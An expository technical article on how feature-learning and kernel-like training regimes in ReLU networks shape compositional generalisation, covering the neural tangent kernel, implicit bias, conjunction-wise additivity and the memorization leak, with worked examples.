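# Feature-learning and kernel-like ReLU networks: how the training regime affects compositional generalisation and context shortcuts

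## What does it mean for a ReLU network to learn features or to behave like a kernel?

A ReLU network is a neural network built from units that compute max(0, u), where u is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. ("ReLU" is short for rectified linear unit.) A unit passes the sum on when it is positive and outputs zero when it is negative. The simplest version has one hidden layer of such units between the input x and the output:

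f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x) + a₂·max(0, w₂·x) + … + aₙ·max(0, wₙ·x)

Each hidden unit has a vector of input weights, w, which determines what it responds to, and a single readout weight, a, which determines how much its response counts in the output. The number of hidden units, n, is the width of the network. The hidden units' responses to an input are the network's features for that input, and together they make up its hidden representation.

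The weights start out random, and gradient descent then adjusts them. Each step computes how the error on the training examples would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

Training can bring a ReLU network's training error to zero in two different ways. In the feature-learning (or rich) regime, the input weights change substantially and the hidden units come to respond to whatever matters for the task. In the kernel (or lazy) regime, the hidden units respond to almost the same things as before training, and the network fits the data by reweighting these initial features. It then acts as a kernel model, an older and much better understood kind of statistical model. Zero training error is compatible with either regime, but the difference shows up on inputs that were not in the training set.

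New combinations of familiar parts are a demanding test of that kind. Anyone who knows the colour pink and knows what an elephant looks like can picture a pink elephant. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, make this example precise. Each input stands for several components, such as a colour and a shape. The network is trained on some of the possible combinations and tested on all the others. Compositional generalisation means answering correctly on these new combinations when each of their components appeared separately in training.

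A network can fail to generalise by relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the rule, and so fails on other data. If nearly all the red objects in a training set are circles, a network can look like a good circle detector while responding only to red. In the main task Lippl and Stachenfeld study, a context cue indicates which of two features determines the answer, and the shortcut is to answer directly from the cue.

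### Fixed features and similarities

The easiest way to understand a kernel model is to freeze a ReLU network's input weights and train only its readout weights, a. The list of hidden responses to an input x, written φ(x), then does not change during training, so the network f(x) = a·φ(x) is a linear model on fixed features.

Suppose the readout weights start at zero. The error on a training example depends on the readout only through that example's features, so each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of φ(x₁), some multiple of φ(x₂), and so on through the training set. The trained readout is therefore c₁φ(x₁) + c₂φ(x₂) + … for some numbers c, and the prediction for any input is

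f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + c₂K(x, x₂) + …, where K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′)

The function K is the kernel, and this way of writing the model is its dual form. K measures how similar two inputs are in terms of the features, so a kernel model's output for a new input depends only on how similar that input is to each training example.

Suppose an input has one slot for each colour and one for each shape, with a 1 in the slots that apply and a 0 elsewhere, and the model uses these slots as its features. A red circle then has similarity 2 with itself, 1 with a red square and 0 with a blue square. If the model is trained on red circles, red squares and blue circles, its prediction for a blue square can draw only on a similarity of 1 with the blue circle and 1 with the red square.

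### From a network to a kernel

In ordinary training all the weights change at once, and it is less obvious why a network should then resemble a kernel model. The argument uses a first-order expansion. Put every weight of the network, input and readout alike, into one long list θ, with starting values θ₀. While θ stays close to θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Here ∇f(x; θ₀) is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each weight, evaluated at the initial weights θ₀. The right-hand side is linear in the weights. The derivatives depend on x but stay fixed during training, so they serve as the fixed features φ(x), and the corresponding kernel is K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀). *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced this kernel under that name.

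In a network with one hidden layer, the derivative of the output with respect to a unit's readout weight a is the unit's response, max(0, w·x). The derivative with respect to its input weights w is a·x if the unit is active on x and zero otherwise. Two inputs are therefore similar under the tangent kernel when they activate the same units, and more similar when the inputs themselves overlap.

The tangent kernel also describes how predictions move during training. With squared error (half the sum of squared differences between output and target) and very small steps, the prediction on any input x changes at the rate

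K(x, x₁)·(y₁ − f(x₁)) + K(x, x₂)·(y₂ − f(x₂)) + …

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the targets. Each training example pulls on the prediction in proportion to its remaining error and its similarity to x. This holds in both regimes, provided that K comes from the current weights. In the kernel regime K at the end of training is almost the K of the beginning, so the similarities that govern generalisation were there before the network had used a single label. In the feature-learning regime K itself changes and comes to reflect the task.

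Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, the tangent kernel at initialisation converges to a fixed function and stays constant throughout training. This function depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. The proof of constancy assumes that the nonlinearity has a bounded second derivative, which the ReLU lacks because of its kink at zero, though they note that the assumption simplifies the proofs and does not seem strictly necessary. They also point out that the hidden layers still contribute to learning in this limit, because the vanishingly small changes in each unit's response add up across many units to a large change in the output.

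It was natural to conclude that width causes the kernel regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that the cause is more general. They looked for the condition under which the loss falls a lot while the derivatives of the network hardly change. For squared error it comes to this quantity being much smaller than 1:

κ = (distance from the initial output to the target) × (size of the second derivatives) ÷ (size of the first derivatives)²

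When the output changes steeply with the weights, a tiny change in the weights is enough to reach the target, and the network's curvature does not matter over such a short distance. The formula contains no width term and is not specific to neural networks. A small κ is sufficient but not necessary for lazy training, so a network with a large κ may still train lazily.

### One unit, two starting points

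A single hidden unit can show both regimes. Its input is 1, and we assume that it stays active. Both of its weights, a and w, start at s, and we subtract the initial output, s², so that the output starts at zero. The model is then f = a·w − s², and the target is 1.

The derivative of f with respect to a is w, and the derivative with respect to w is a, so the tangent kernel is a² + w². The two weights start equal and receive equal updates, so they stay equal. Training ends when a² = s² + 1. The second derivatives have size 1, so κ = 1/(2s²).

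| | Start at 10 | Start at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight after training | 10.05 | 1.00 |
| Growth of each weight | 0.5% | 100-fold |
| Tangent kernel before and after | 200, then 202 | 0.0002, then 2.0002 |
| Growth of the kernel | 1% | about 10,000-fold |
| Final weight according to the first-order expansion | 10.05 | 50.01 |
| κ | 0.005 | 5,000 |

From a start of 10, the expansion gives the right answer to two decimal places, and a kernel model could replace the unit with almost no loss. From a start of 0.01, the expansion is useless because it predicts final weights of about 50, at which the real unit would output about 2,500 instead of 1. Training from the smaller start is also slower. Near zero, each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow slowly at first, and with the same step size the unit takes more than a thousand times as long to get halfway to the target.

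With one unit and one input, the weights can only grow. In a larger network, the input weights can also change direction, which is how the network learns new features. Chizat and colleagues illustrated this by training a "student" network of 20 hidden units on 15 points in the plane, with targets supplied by a "teacher" network of three hidden units. From small initial weights, the student's units moved until they lined up with the teacher's three directions. From large initial weights, they barely moved, yet the student still reached nearly zero training error. In a harder version with 100 input dimensions, 1,000 examples and 50 hidden units, the error on new data rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at exactly the error of the linearised model.

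When a ReLU network is trained for classification from small initial weights, its input weights tend to change direction before they grow. *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (Yeom, Ha and Lee, 2026) summarises earlier work that describes two phases. In the early phase, the input weights rotate towards particular directions in the data while the output stays small and the loss hardly falls. Once the directions have settled, the weights grow and the loss drops.

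### What decides the regime

The one-unit example extends to a small formula that puts the main influences side by side. Take n identical units in place of one, and multiply the summed output by a constant α. To reach a target of 1, the tangent kernel has to grow by a fraction

1 ÷ (α·n·s²)

of its initial value. A large starting weight, a large width and a large output multiplier all make this fraction small and push the model into the kernel regime. For a target other than 1 the fraction scales with the target, since the output then has further to travel.

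Experimenters usually vary the initialisation scale, which is the size of the weights before training. It appears squared because the output multiplies two weights together. More generally, Chizat and colleagues show that in a network of q layers without bias terms, multiplying all the initial weights by λ has the same effect on κ as multiplying the output by λ to the power q. Yeom and colleagues likewise prove that the initialisation scale and an output multiplier essentially control the same quantity, whose inverse they call the feature learning strength.

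Large initial weights normally produce a large initial output, which training would then have to cancel. Experimenters avoid this by subtracting the initial output, as in the one-unit example, or by creating the hidden units in pairs with identical input weights and opposite readout weights, so that the output starts at exactly zero.

The effect of width depends on how the rest of the network scales with it. If each weight keeps a fixed size as n grows, the fraction above shrinks and the kernel regime follows. If the weights shrink like 1/√n, then n·s² stays constant and features keep changing at any width. Chizat and colleagues found the same contrast in two-layer ReLU networks. Wider networks became lazy and did poorly on new data when the output had a prefactor of 1/√n, but the test error stayed close to zero when the prefactor was 1/n.

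These prefactors are part of the parameterisation, which is how the network's function is written in terms of its weights. Jacot and colleagues place a factor of 1/√n outside the weights, whereas common practice makes the initial weights themselves smaller. Both versions can express the same functions and can start from the same one, but the outside factor makes the output less sensitive to each weight, so gradient descent moves the weights differently. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore fall into different regimes.

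Training time matters too, at least in classification. The logistic loss, the usual loss for classifiers, never reaches zero, and the weights keep growing. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) shows that, for a class of linear models, training converges in the limit of infinite time to the solution typical of feature learning, however large the initial weights. The initialisation scale then determines how long the kernel-like phase lasts.

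Lippl and Stachenfeld train ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and vary a factor σ, which sets the size of the initial weights, from 10⁻⁶ to 1. They call the networks with σ = 1 lazy and those with σ = 10⁻⁶ rich. Networks in everyday use fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) rescaled a standard initialisation in several ReLU networks and found that the unscaled version lay just outside the kernel regime.

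### How to tell which regime a network was in

The most direct check is to compare the tangent kernel before and after training. Woodworth and colleagues measured the angle between the derivatives at the start and end of training. Lippl and Stachenfeld applied a similar check to convolutional networks and found that the tangent kernel had changed substantially, so their kernel theory could describe those networks only approximately.

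A check for ReLU networks that takes less computation is to measure the percentage of units that are active on the same inputs after training as before. Chizat and colleagues call this the stability of activations, and a value near 100% is a strong sign that the network has stayed close to its linearised version. Other researchers track how far the weights have moved, or look at the hidden representation. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) measure how easily a linear readout can separate the clouds of hidden responses for different classes, and they argue that "rich" covers several distinct kinds of learning.

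The training regime affects how well a network generalises on ordinary image data. Woodworth and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from many initialisation scales. Every network classified all the training images correctly. The error on new images was about 1.4% for scales up to twice the standard one, and about 2.4% for scales of 50 times the standard and above. Training only the readout gave an error of 2.7%, so the networks with large initialisation scales gained little from training their hidden layer.

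Chizat and colleagues report a much wider gap on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A widened version of the convolutional network VGG-11 reached 89.7% accuracy on new images with standard training and 61.7% when they forced it into the lazy regime. That gap overstates how much accuracy is lost by keeping features fixed. The lazy network classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly because the linearised problem was numerically hard to solve, and a different method with fixed random features reached 84.2%. The MNIST comparison is cleaner because all of its networks fitted the training data. Yeom and colleagues found the best accuracy at an intermediate strength of feature learning, so more is not always better.

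### Which solution each regime favours

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples in infinitely many ways, and these fits give different predictions on new inputs. Gradient descent reaches a different fit in the feature-learning regime than in the kernel-like regime.

In a kernel model with squared error, gradient descent from a zero readout finds the fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm, i.e. the smallest sum of squared readout weights. This follows from the dual form, in which the trained readout is a linear combination of the training examples' features. Any other readout that fits equals this one plus some vector v. Since both readouts fit, v must give zero on every training example. It is therefore perpendicular to all the training features and to the trained readout, so adding it makes the readout longer. When a whole network trains in the kernel regime,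 the same argument applies to the change in all its weights, so training finds the fit that moves the weights least from their starting point.

A similar result holds for classification with the logistic loss. The readout grows without limit, but Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that its direction converges to the one with the largest margin. The margin is the smallest score by which any training example is correctly classified, for a readout of fixed length. The shortest readout that achieves a fixed margin has the same direction, so this is also a preference for a small ℓ2 norm. The direction converges very slowly and keeps changing long after the training error has reached zero.

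For feature learning, the clearest results come from a model that Woodworth and colleagues could solve completely. It is a linear regression in which each coefficient β is a difference of two squares, β = u² − v², and every u and v starts at the same value s. The predictions are linear in the input, but the squares act like a second layer, and that is enough to produce both regimes. They proved that, whenever training with squared error reaches a perfect fit, it is the fit that minimises

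Q(β) = s²·[q(β₁/s²) + q(β₂/s²) + …], where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

The function q behaves like z²/4 for small z and like |z|·log|z| for large z. A large s therefore leads to the fit with the smallest sum of squares, as in a kernel model. As s approaches zero, the preferred fit becomes the one with the smallest sum of absolute values (the ℓ1 norm), which tends to have few nonzero coefficients.

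A case with one training example makes the difference concrete. Let its two features have the values 1 and 2, and let the target be 2, so that any coefficients with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fit perfectly. The formula yields these solutions for the two starting values from before:

- From s = 10, training ends at β₁ = 0.40 and β₂ = 0.80, which is the fit with the smallest sum of squares.
- From s = 0.01, it ends at β₁ = 0.01 and β₂ = 0.995, very near the fit (0, 1) that has the smallest sum of absolute values.

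Both fit the example. On a new input with only the first feature present, they predict 0.40 and 0.01.

Training concentrates on one feature because each weight grows in proportion to its own size. This growth compounds, and it does so twice as fast for the second feature as for the first. If the weights start tiny, they must compound for a long time before they noticeably affect the output, and by then the second coefficient is about a hundred times as large as the first. If the weights start at 10, training ends before any compounding sets in, and the second coefficient is only twice the first.

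This preference helps when the true rule involves few features. If only r out of d features matter, Woodworth and colleagues note that the small-ℓ1 fit needs on the order of r·log d examples, while the small-ℓ2 fit needs on the order of d. However, the ℓ1 extreme is harder to reach, because s may have to be exponentially small, whereas a moderately large s already gives almost exactly the kernel solution at the ℓ2 extreme. This asymmetry largely disappears in deeper versions of the model.

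ReLU networks have a similar link between small weights and few features. Doubling a unit's input weight vector w and halving its readout weight a leaves its output unchanged. Among all such equivalent settings, the sum of squares a² + ‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w, is smallest when |a| = ‖w‖, and it then equals 2·|a|·‖w‖. Keeping a network's total squared weight small therefore means keeping the sum of |a|·‖w‖ over its units small. This is again a sum of absolute sizes, and keeping it small favours solutions that rely on a few directions of input weights. Units that share a direction act as a single feature. Lippl and Stachenfeld use this tendency towards a low total weight norm and a sparse set of features to explain how their rich networks behave.

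The proofs for ReLU networks are less complete than those for kernels. For classification, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chizat and Bach, 2020) comes closest to a complete proof. It shows that training both layers of an infinitely wide two-layer network with the logistic loss leads to the classifier with the largest margin relative to the variation norm, which is essentially the sum of |a|·‖w‖ just described. Training only the readout leads to the largest margin relative to a kernel norm. The theorem assumes that the initial weights cover every direction and that training converges in a certain sense. Chizat and Bach leave proving this convergence as an open problem. The theorem also assumes a differentiable activation, which excludes the ReLU, although their experiments with ReLU networks agree with it.

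For squared error, experiments on networks with a single input suggest that training from small initial weights favours few features. Woodworth and colleagues trained ReLU networks of width 10,000 to pass through a handful of points. The learned function joined the points with straight lines when the initial weights were small, and was a smooth curve resembling a cubic spline when they were large. Straight segments need few kinks, and each kink takes a hidden unit, so we would expect straight lines if training favoured few features.

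No general theorem of the same form can support it. In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2020), Vardi and Shamir proved that even for a single ReLU unit, no explicit function of the weights captures which fit gradient descent selects under squared error. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (2022) explains that, as a result, no non-trivial function of the weights, including their total norm, is guaranteed to be minimised whenever gradient descent reaches a perfect fit. Vardi and Shamir also show that an approximate description is possible for the single unit, so the norm can still be a useful guide, but predictions based on it for a particular ReLU network need to be checked against the trained weights.

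## What can a kernel model do with new combinations of familiar parts?

A kernel model's predictions depend only on similarities between inputs. Lippl and Stachenfeld use this to derive a limit on what such a model can compute for a new combination of familiar components. They also show that a model can stay within this limit and learn the right rule but still give distorted answers.

### Inputs made of components

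In the theory, an input has C components, each with a finite set of possible values. For example, a coloured shape has C = 2. The target can be any function of the components.

When each value has its own slot, as in the earlier example of the red circle, the similarity between two inputs is the number of components they share. Lippl and Stachenfeld consider a wider class of representations, which they call compositionally structured, where the similarity can take any value as long as it depends only on the number of shared components.

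This condition is strict. Two red objects of different shapes must be exactly as similar as two circles of different colours, and orange cannot be closer to red than to blue. Lippl and Stachenfeld chose it deliberately, because if orange and red had similar features, a model could give the right answer for an orange square by treating it as a red one, without combining parts.

A linear readout from the slots can only add up one value per component. It cannot fit even the training data when components interact, for instance when red means "yes" for circles and "no" for squares. A hidden layer of ReLU units with random weights removes this obstacle, because some of its units respond to particular combinations. One might expect such a layer to scramble the orderly similarities of the slots, but a very wide layer preserves them. Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, calculated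 the similarity between the hidden responses to two inputs x and x′ when the layer is infinitely wide and its weights are Gaussian. Up to a constant factor, it is

‖x‖·‖x′‖·(sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ) ÷ π

where θ is the angle between the inputs. All slot inputs have the same length, and the cosine of the angle between two of them is the fraction of components they share. The number of shared components is therefore the only thing that can affect the result. For coloured shapes, the similarity relative to that of identical inputs is 0.61 with one shared component and 0.32 with none.

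The hidden responses also have equal lengths, so the same argument applies to each further random layer. The tangent kernel of a wide random network has the property too. The theory therefore covers networks that train all their weights in the kernel regime as well as those that train only the readout.

### Why the predictions are sums

The limit on new combinations follows from splitting the kernel into pieces. Take two components, and write K₀, K₁ and K₂ for the similarity between inputs that share none, one or both of them. Define

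δ₀ = K₀, δ₁ = K₁ − δ₀, δ₂ = K₂ − 2δ₁ − δ₀

Each δ is the extra similarity that remains after subtracting what the smaller overlaps already explain. Now let s₁ be 1 if two inputs have the same colour and 0 if they do not, and let s₂ do the same for shape. In every case,

K(x, x′) = δ₀ + δ₁·s₁ + δ₁·s₂ + δ₂·s₁·s₂

The dual form of the model, c₁K(x, x₁) + c₂K(x, x₂) + …, therefore splits into four sums in the same way. The first is a constant. The second is δ₁ times the total weight c of all training examples that have the colour of x, and this depends on nothing but the colour. The third depends only on the shape. The fourth is δ₂ times the weight of the training example with exactly this colour and this shape. Writing z₁ and z₂ for the two components, and leaving out the constant, we get

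f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂) on a training input

f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) on a new combination

The last term is zero for a new combination because no training example matches that combination. If blue squares are missing from the training set, the model's output for a blue square is its value for blue plus its value for square.

With more components, the proof goes through one subset of components at a time. Each subset adds to the model's output δ times the total weight of the training examples that agree with x on that whole subset, or zero if there are none. Lippl and Stachenfeld call a particular combination of two or more components a conjunction. They prove that every kernel model with a compositionally structured representation is conjunction-wise additive, meaning it sums one value for each component and each conjunction in x that also occurred in training.

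Suppose objects also differ in size, and the model is tested on small red circles. If the training set included large red circles and small blue circles but no small red objects, the model can use a value for "red circle" and one for "small circle", but it has none for "small red" or "small red circle".

As long as the δ of the full conjunction is positive, the model has a separate adjustable value for every training input, so it has the capacity to fit any training labels. Only its answers to new combinations have to be sums.

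### Tasks it can and cannot solve

For two components, the theorem leads to a simple check. Take two values a and b of the first component and two values c and d of the second, and suppose that all four combinations are new. A sum of component values must satisfy

f(a, c) + f(b, d) = f(a, d) + f(b, c)

because each side contains the same four values. Multiplication of numbers fails this check. With 1 and 2 as the values of both components, the left side should be 1 + 4 and the right side 2 + 2. Lippl and Stachenfeld sort a range of tasks in this way.

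| Task with two components | Can a sum of values solve it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic addition: add the hidden numbers behind two symbols | Yes | The target is itself a sum |
| AND, OR | Yes | A threshold on a sum gives the right class |
| Transitive ordering: decide which of two items ranks higher | Yes | Subtract one rank from the other |
| Symbolic multiplication | No | The four-way check fails |
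| XOR: decide whether exactly one of two components is "true" | No | The required signs contradict each other |
| Transitive equivalence: decide whether two items belong to the same class | No | The same contradiction as for XOR |

The entry for AND needs a qualification, because a sum can classify AND correctly even though its numerical value is a product. Only the sign of the total matters. If each "true" component contributes 1, each "false" one contributes 0 and the constant is −1.5, the total is positive only when both components are true. A constant of −0.5 gives OR. The model can apply this to new pairs once training has established which values count as true.

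Transitive ordering is a classic test in psychology, where it is called transitive inference. Subjects learn that A beats B and that B beats C, then choose between A and C. Experimenters have given versions of it to people, monkeys, rats, fish and wasps. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, analysed how kernel models generalise on this task. A model trained on neighbouring pairs assigns each item a rank and compares the items in new pairs by the difference between their ranks. If the training data contain several separate hierarchies, the model also uses these ranks to compare items from different hierarchies.

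Transitive equivalence looks like a close relative, since it too requires chaining: if A and B match and B and C match, then A and C match. Suppose that A, B and C form one class and D, E and F another, and that a positive output means "same class". Let the pairs A–C, D–F, A–F and D–C all be new. The first two require

f₁(A) + f₂(C) > 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(F) > 0

and the other two require

f₁(A) + f₂(F) < 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(C) < 0

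Adding the first two inequalities shows that f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(C) + f₂(F) must be positive, and adding the other two shows that the same sum must be negative, so no choice of values satisfies all four. More data of the same kind does not help, as long as these four pairs stay out of the training set. XOR has the same structure, with "true" and "false" as the two classes.

For three or more components, one can list the conjunctions that the new inputs share with training inputs and check whether a sum over them can produce the target. Context dependence, in which a cue determines which of two features matters, passes this test because every pairing of the cue with a feature value occurs in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld also describe a variant that fails, in which several cues stand for the same context and the new inputs pair a cue with feature values that never appeared with it in training.

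### Salience

A kernel model can in principle solve a task that passes the test. But many sums fit the training data, and whether the model solves the task depends on which one gradient descent finds. That depends on how strongly the representation codes single components compared with conjunctions.

The δ values already measure this, apart from the overall scale. Lippl and Stachenfeld divide them by their total and call the result the salience. In general, with K_k as the similarity between inputs that share k components, the recursion is

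δ_k = K_k − (the sum of δ over all smaller subsets of these k components, including the empty one)

and the salience S(k;C) is δ_k divided by the sum of δ over all non-empty subsets of the C components. It is thus the normalised share of the representation that codes one specific conjunction of k components, with k = 1 standing for a single component. For C = 2 there are two single components and one pair, so 2·S(1;2) + S(2;2) = 1. The baseline δ₀ does not enter, because it affects only the constant in the prediction and often has little influence on the rest.

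Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, make this decomposition concrete for two components. They prove that any compositionally structured representation is, up to a rotation, a list of features with one slot for each value of each component, one slot for each pair of values, and one unit that is always active. Representations differ only in how strongly these groups respond. The plain slot representation has no pair slots, so S(1;2) = 0.5 and S(2;2) = 0. For a single random ReLU layer, Cheng and Lippl put S(2;2) at about 0.15.

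Applying Cho and Saul's formula repeatedly gives the similarity between two inputs in deeper random networks. These values assume infinitely wide layers without bias terms, with the similarity of identical inputs set to 1.

| Random ReLU layers | Similarity, one component shared | Similarity, none shared | S(1;2) | S(2;2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
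| 3 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

Every random ReLU layer makes the representations of different inputs more alike. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) describes how a network under standard initialisation approaches a constant function as its depth grows, and so loses the ability to distinguish its inputs. Salience is normalised to remove this overall increase in similarity, but the balance between components and conjunctions still shifts with depth.

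If we define the gap between two inputs as 1 minus their similarity, this happens because larger gaps shrink proportionally faster. When the gap is small, each layer reduces it by about 0.3 times the gap to the power 1.5, so a gap four times as large shrinks by twice the proportion. The gap between inputs that share no components therefore approaches the gap between inputs that share one. In the table, these gaps start at 1.00 and 0.50 and fall to 0.13 and 0.10 after ten layers. Once they are practically equal, sharing one component no longer makes two inputs noticeably more similar than sharing none, and the only distinction left is between identical and different inputs.

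Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that as depth goes to infinity, S(C;C) goes to 1 and all other saliences go to 0. They establish one inequality in the proof by inspecting a plot, but the argument from the gaps leads to the same limit. In this limit, the model is a lookup table that stores the answer for each training input separately and cannot distinguish one new combination from another. The saliences approach the limit slowly, and after ten layers single components still account for two fifths of the salience.

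With three components, one random ReLU layer gives a salience of about 0.27 to each component, 0.06 to each pair and 0.02 to the triple. Adding more layers first raises and then lowers the salience of the pairs, while the salience of the triple keeps rising. The best depth for a task can therefore depend on which conjunctions its rule needs.

### The memorization leak

A random ReLU layer gives the full conjunction a positive salience, which hurts performance even in the easiest compositional task. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's version of symbolic addition, two symbols stand for numbers between −4 and 4, and the target is their sum. The training set contains complete rows and columns of the 9-by-9 table of pairs. The smallest training set consists of all pairs in which at least one number is 0.

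Adding component values solves this task perfectly, and every component value can be worked out from the training set. Yet a kernel model with S(1;2) = 0.4 fits the training pairs exactly but underestimates the new sums by a third. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this the memorization leak. The model fits the training pairs partly by learning the rule and partly by memorizing them, and the memorized part is missing from its predictions for new pairs.

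The explicit features of Cheng and Lippl make it easy to see why. A group of slots with high salience responds strongly, so a small readout weight is enough to produce a given contribution. Apart from a common factor, the squared length of the readout is

(sum of all f₁² and f₂²) ÷ S(1;2) + (sum of all f₁₂²) ÷ S(2;2)

Training selects the fit that minimises this quantity. For the training pair (3, 0), the values of 3, of 0 and of their conjunction must add up to 3. The value of 0 is zero by symmetry. Squares penalise large contributions more than proportionally, so the quantity is smaller when the 3 is divided between f₁(3) and f₁₂(3, 0), in the ratio of their saliences, than when all of it goes into f₁(3). With S(1;2) = 0.4 and S(2;2) = 0.2, that ratio is 2 to 1, so f₁(3) is 2 and f₁₂(3, 0) is 1.

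The model shrinks every number to two thirds of its value, so for the new pair (3, 2) it predicts 2 + 1.33 = 3.33 instead of 5.

More training rows reduce the leak. Suppose that p numbers serve as training rows and columns, and that these numbers average zero, as do all the numbers together. A number v from outside this group then occurs with p different partners. Its own value f₁(v) helps to fit all p of those training pairs, whereas each conjunction value helps with only one. At the minimum of the squared length, the marginal costs balance:

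f₁(v) ÷ S(1;2) = p·(v − f₁(v)) ÷ S(2;2)

The partners' own numbers drop out of this equation because they average zero. Writing S for S(1;2), substituting 1 − 2S for S(2;2) and solving for f₁(v) gives f₁(v) = m·v, with

m = p·S ÷ (1 + (p − 2)·S)

The prediction for a new pair is m times the correct sum. Lippl and Stachenfeld derive the same formula differently, by solving directly for the weights of the training examples. With S = 0.4, m is 0.67 for p = 1 and 0.86 for p = 3, so using three training rows instead of one raises the prediction for (3, 2) from 3.33 to 4.29.

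Only a representation with S = 0.5, which has no conjunctive part, has zero leak at every p. With a single training row, m for the random networks in the depth table falls from 0.74 after one layer to 0.51 after three and 0.26 after ten.

The size of the numbers used for training does not appear in the formula. A kernel model does equally well whether it is trained on the rows for −4, 0 and 4 and tested on numbers in between, or trained on the rows for −1, 0 and 1 and tested on numbers outside that range, although many people would expect the second case to be harder. The representation gives the values no built-in order, so the model does not distinguish numbers inside the training range from numbers outside it.

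The leak matters more when the model must predict a magnitude, because a factor of 0.67 is then a large error. In two-class classification, shrinking all outputs by the same factor doesn't change their signs. Lippl and Stachenfeld give a minimal example in which the label depends only on the first component and the second never varies during training. When the second component takes a new value, the output falls to S ÷ (1 − S) of its training size, which is again 0.67 for S = 0.4. The classification is still correct, but the margin is smaller, so noise in the inputs could change it more easily.

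### Rules with exceptions

Conjunctive features can do harm, but a model needs them to store the exceptions that real regularities often have. Cheng and Lippl study this in a version of transitive ordering. The model learns that each item in a list of nine beats the next one, but also that item 6 beats item 4. Items 4, 5 and 6 therefore form a loop, as in rock, paper, scissors, which no ranking can reproduce.

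With S(2;2) = 0, the model gives the three items of the loop equal ranks, so it gets the loop wrong but orders the rest of the list correctly. With S(2;2) = 1, it stores the loop and all other training pairs, but cannot compare any pair it was not trained on. Between these extremes, it can learn the loop and still compare untrained pairs, but the exception disturbs the ranks of other items.

The squared length of the readout is smallest when all ranks are close to zero. This pulls both the part of the list before the loop and the part after it towards zero, lowering the ranks of early items and raising those of late ones. If conjunctions are salient enough, the conjunctive values can correct the resulting errors within the loop while adding little to the squared length, and the two parts shift so far that item 7 outranks item 3. Without the exception, kernel models never make such an error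 unless their representation is fully conjunctive. A mostly compositional representation with a small conjunctive part does best here.

### Looser similarities

The theory assumes that components are categories, that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, and that the representation is fixed. The theorem still holds if similarity also depends on which components they share, for instance if a shared colour makes objects more similar than a shared shape does. The proof is the same, except that each subset of components has its own δ.

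Real representations also contain accidental similarities. Lippl and Stachenfeld model these by assigning a random Gaussian vector to every component value and every conjunction, and representing an input as the sum of its vectors. Two colours may then have similar vectors by chance, and a single model can deviate considerably from a conjunction-wise sum. But they prove that the average prediction over many random draws is conjunction-wise additive. The vector for a conjunction that did not occur in training is independent of everything the model has learned, so it raises the output as often as it lowers it.

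In simulations with 100 random representations of 100 dimensions each, shrinkage in symbolic addition varied widely between representations but averaged close to m. On transitive equivalence, the models learned the training pairs but stayed at chance on new pairs.

Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained readouts on the representations of 1,800 existing image models, using the horizontal and vertical position of a shape as the two components. This case is harder because neighbouring positions probably have similar features in such models, and these systematic similarities violate the condition. Averaged over random assignments of positions to roles, the predictions were still largely additive, and none of the models solved transitive equivalence systematically. However, the error in symbolic addition did not decrease with S(1;2) as the formula for the leak would suggest, so the results support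 the limit to sums better than the account of which sum the model selects.

The assumption of a fixed representation matters most for transitive equivalence. The contradiction between the four pairs arises because A is no more similar to C than to F, and training a kernel model cannot change these similarities. Training in the feature-learning regime can change them, and ReLU networks trained from small initial weights solve the task.

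## Which new combinations does feature learning make solvable?

Feature learning can change the similarities that keep kernel models from solving transitive equivalence. To test whether this is enough to solve the task, Lippl and Stachenfeld trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on it, starting from either large or small initial weights.

### Transitive equivalence

The network had to classify two items as belonging to the same class or not, with A, B and C in one class and D, E and F in the other. It could get the new pairs right only by chaining pairs from training.

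Networks in the kernel and feature-learning regimes both learned the training pairs, but only those in the feature-learning regime got the new pairs right. Networks of various depths also generalised with a less extreme initialisation scale, σ = 0.1.

Four hidden units are enough to solve the task. In the table, each unit has one weight for every item in the first position and one for every item in the second.

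| Unit | First item from A, B, C | First item from D, E, F | Second item from A, B, C | Second item from D, E, F | Active when | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ | both are from A, B, C | positive |
| 2 | −½ | ½ | −½ | ½ | both are from D, E, F | positive |
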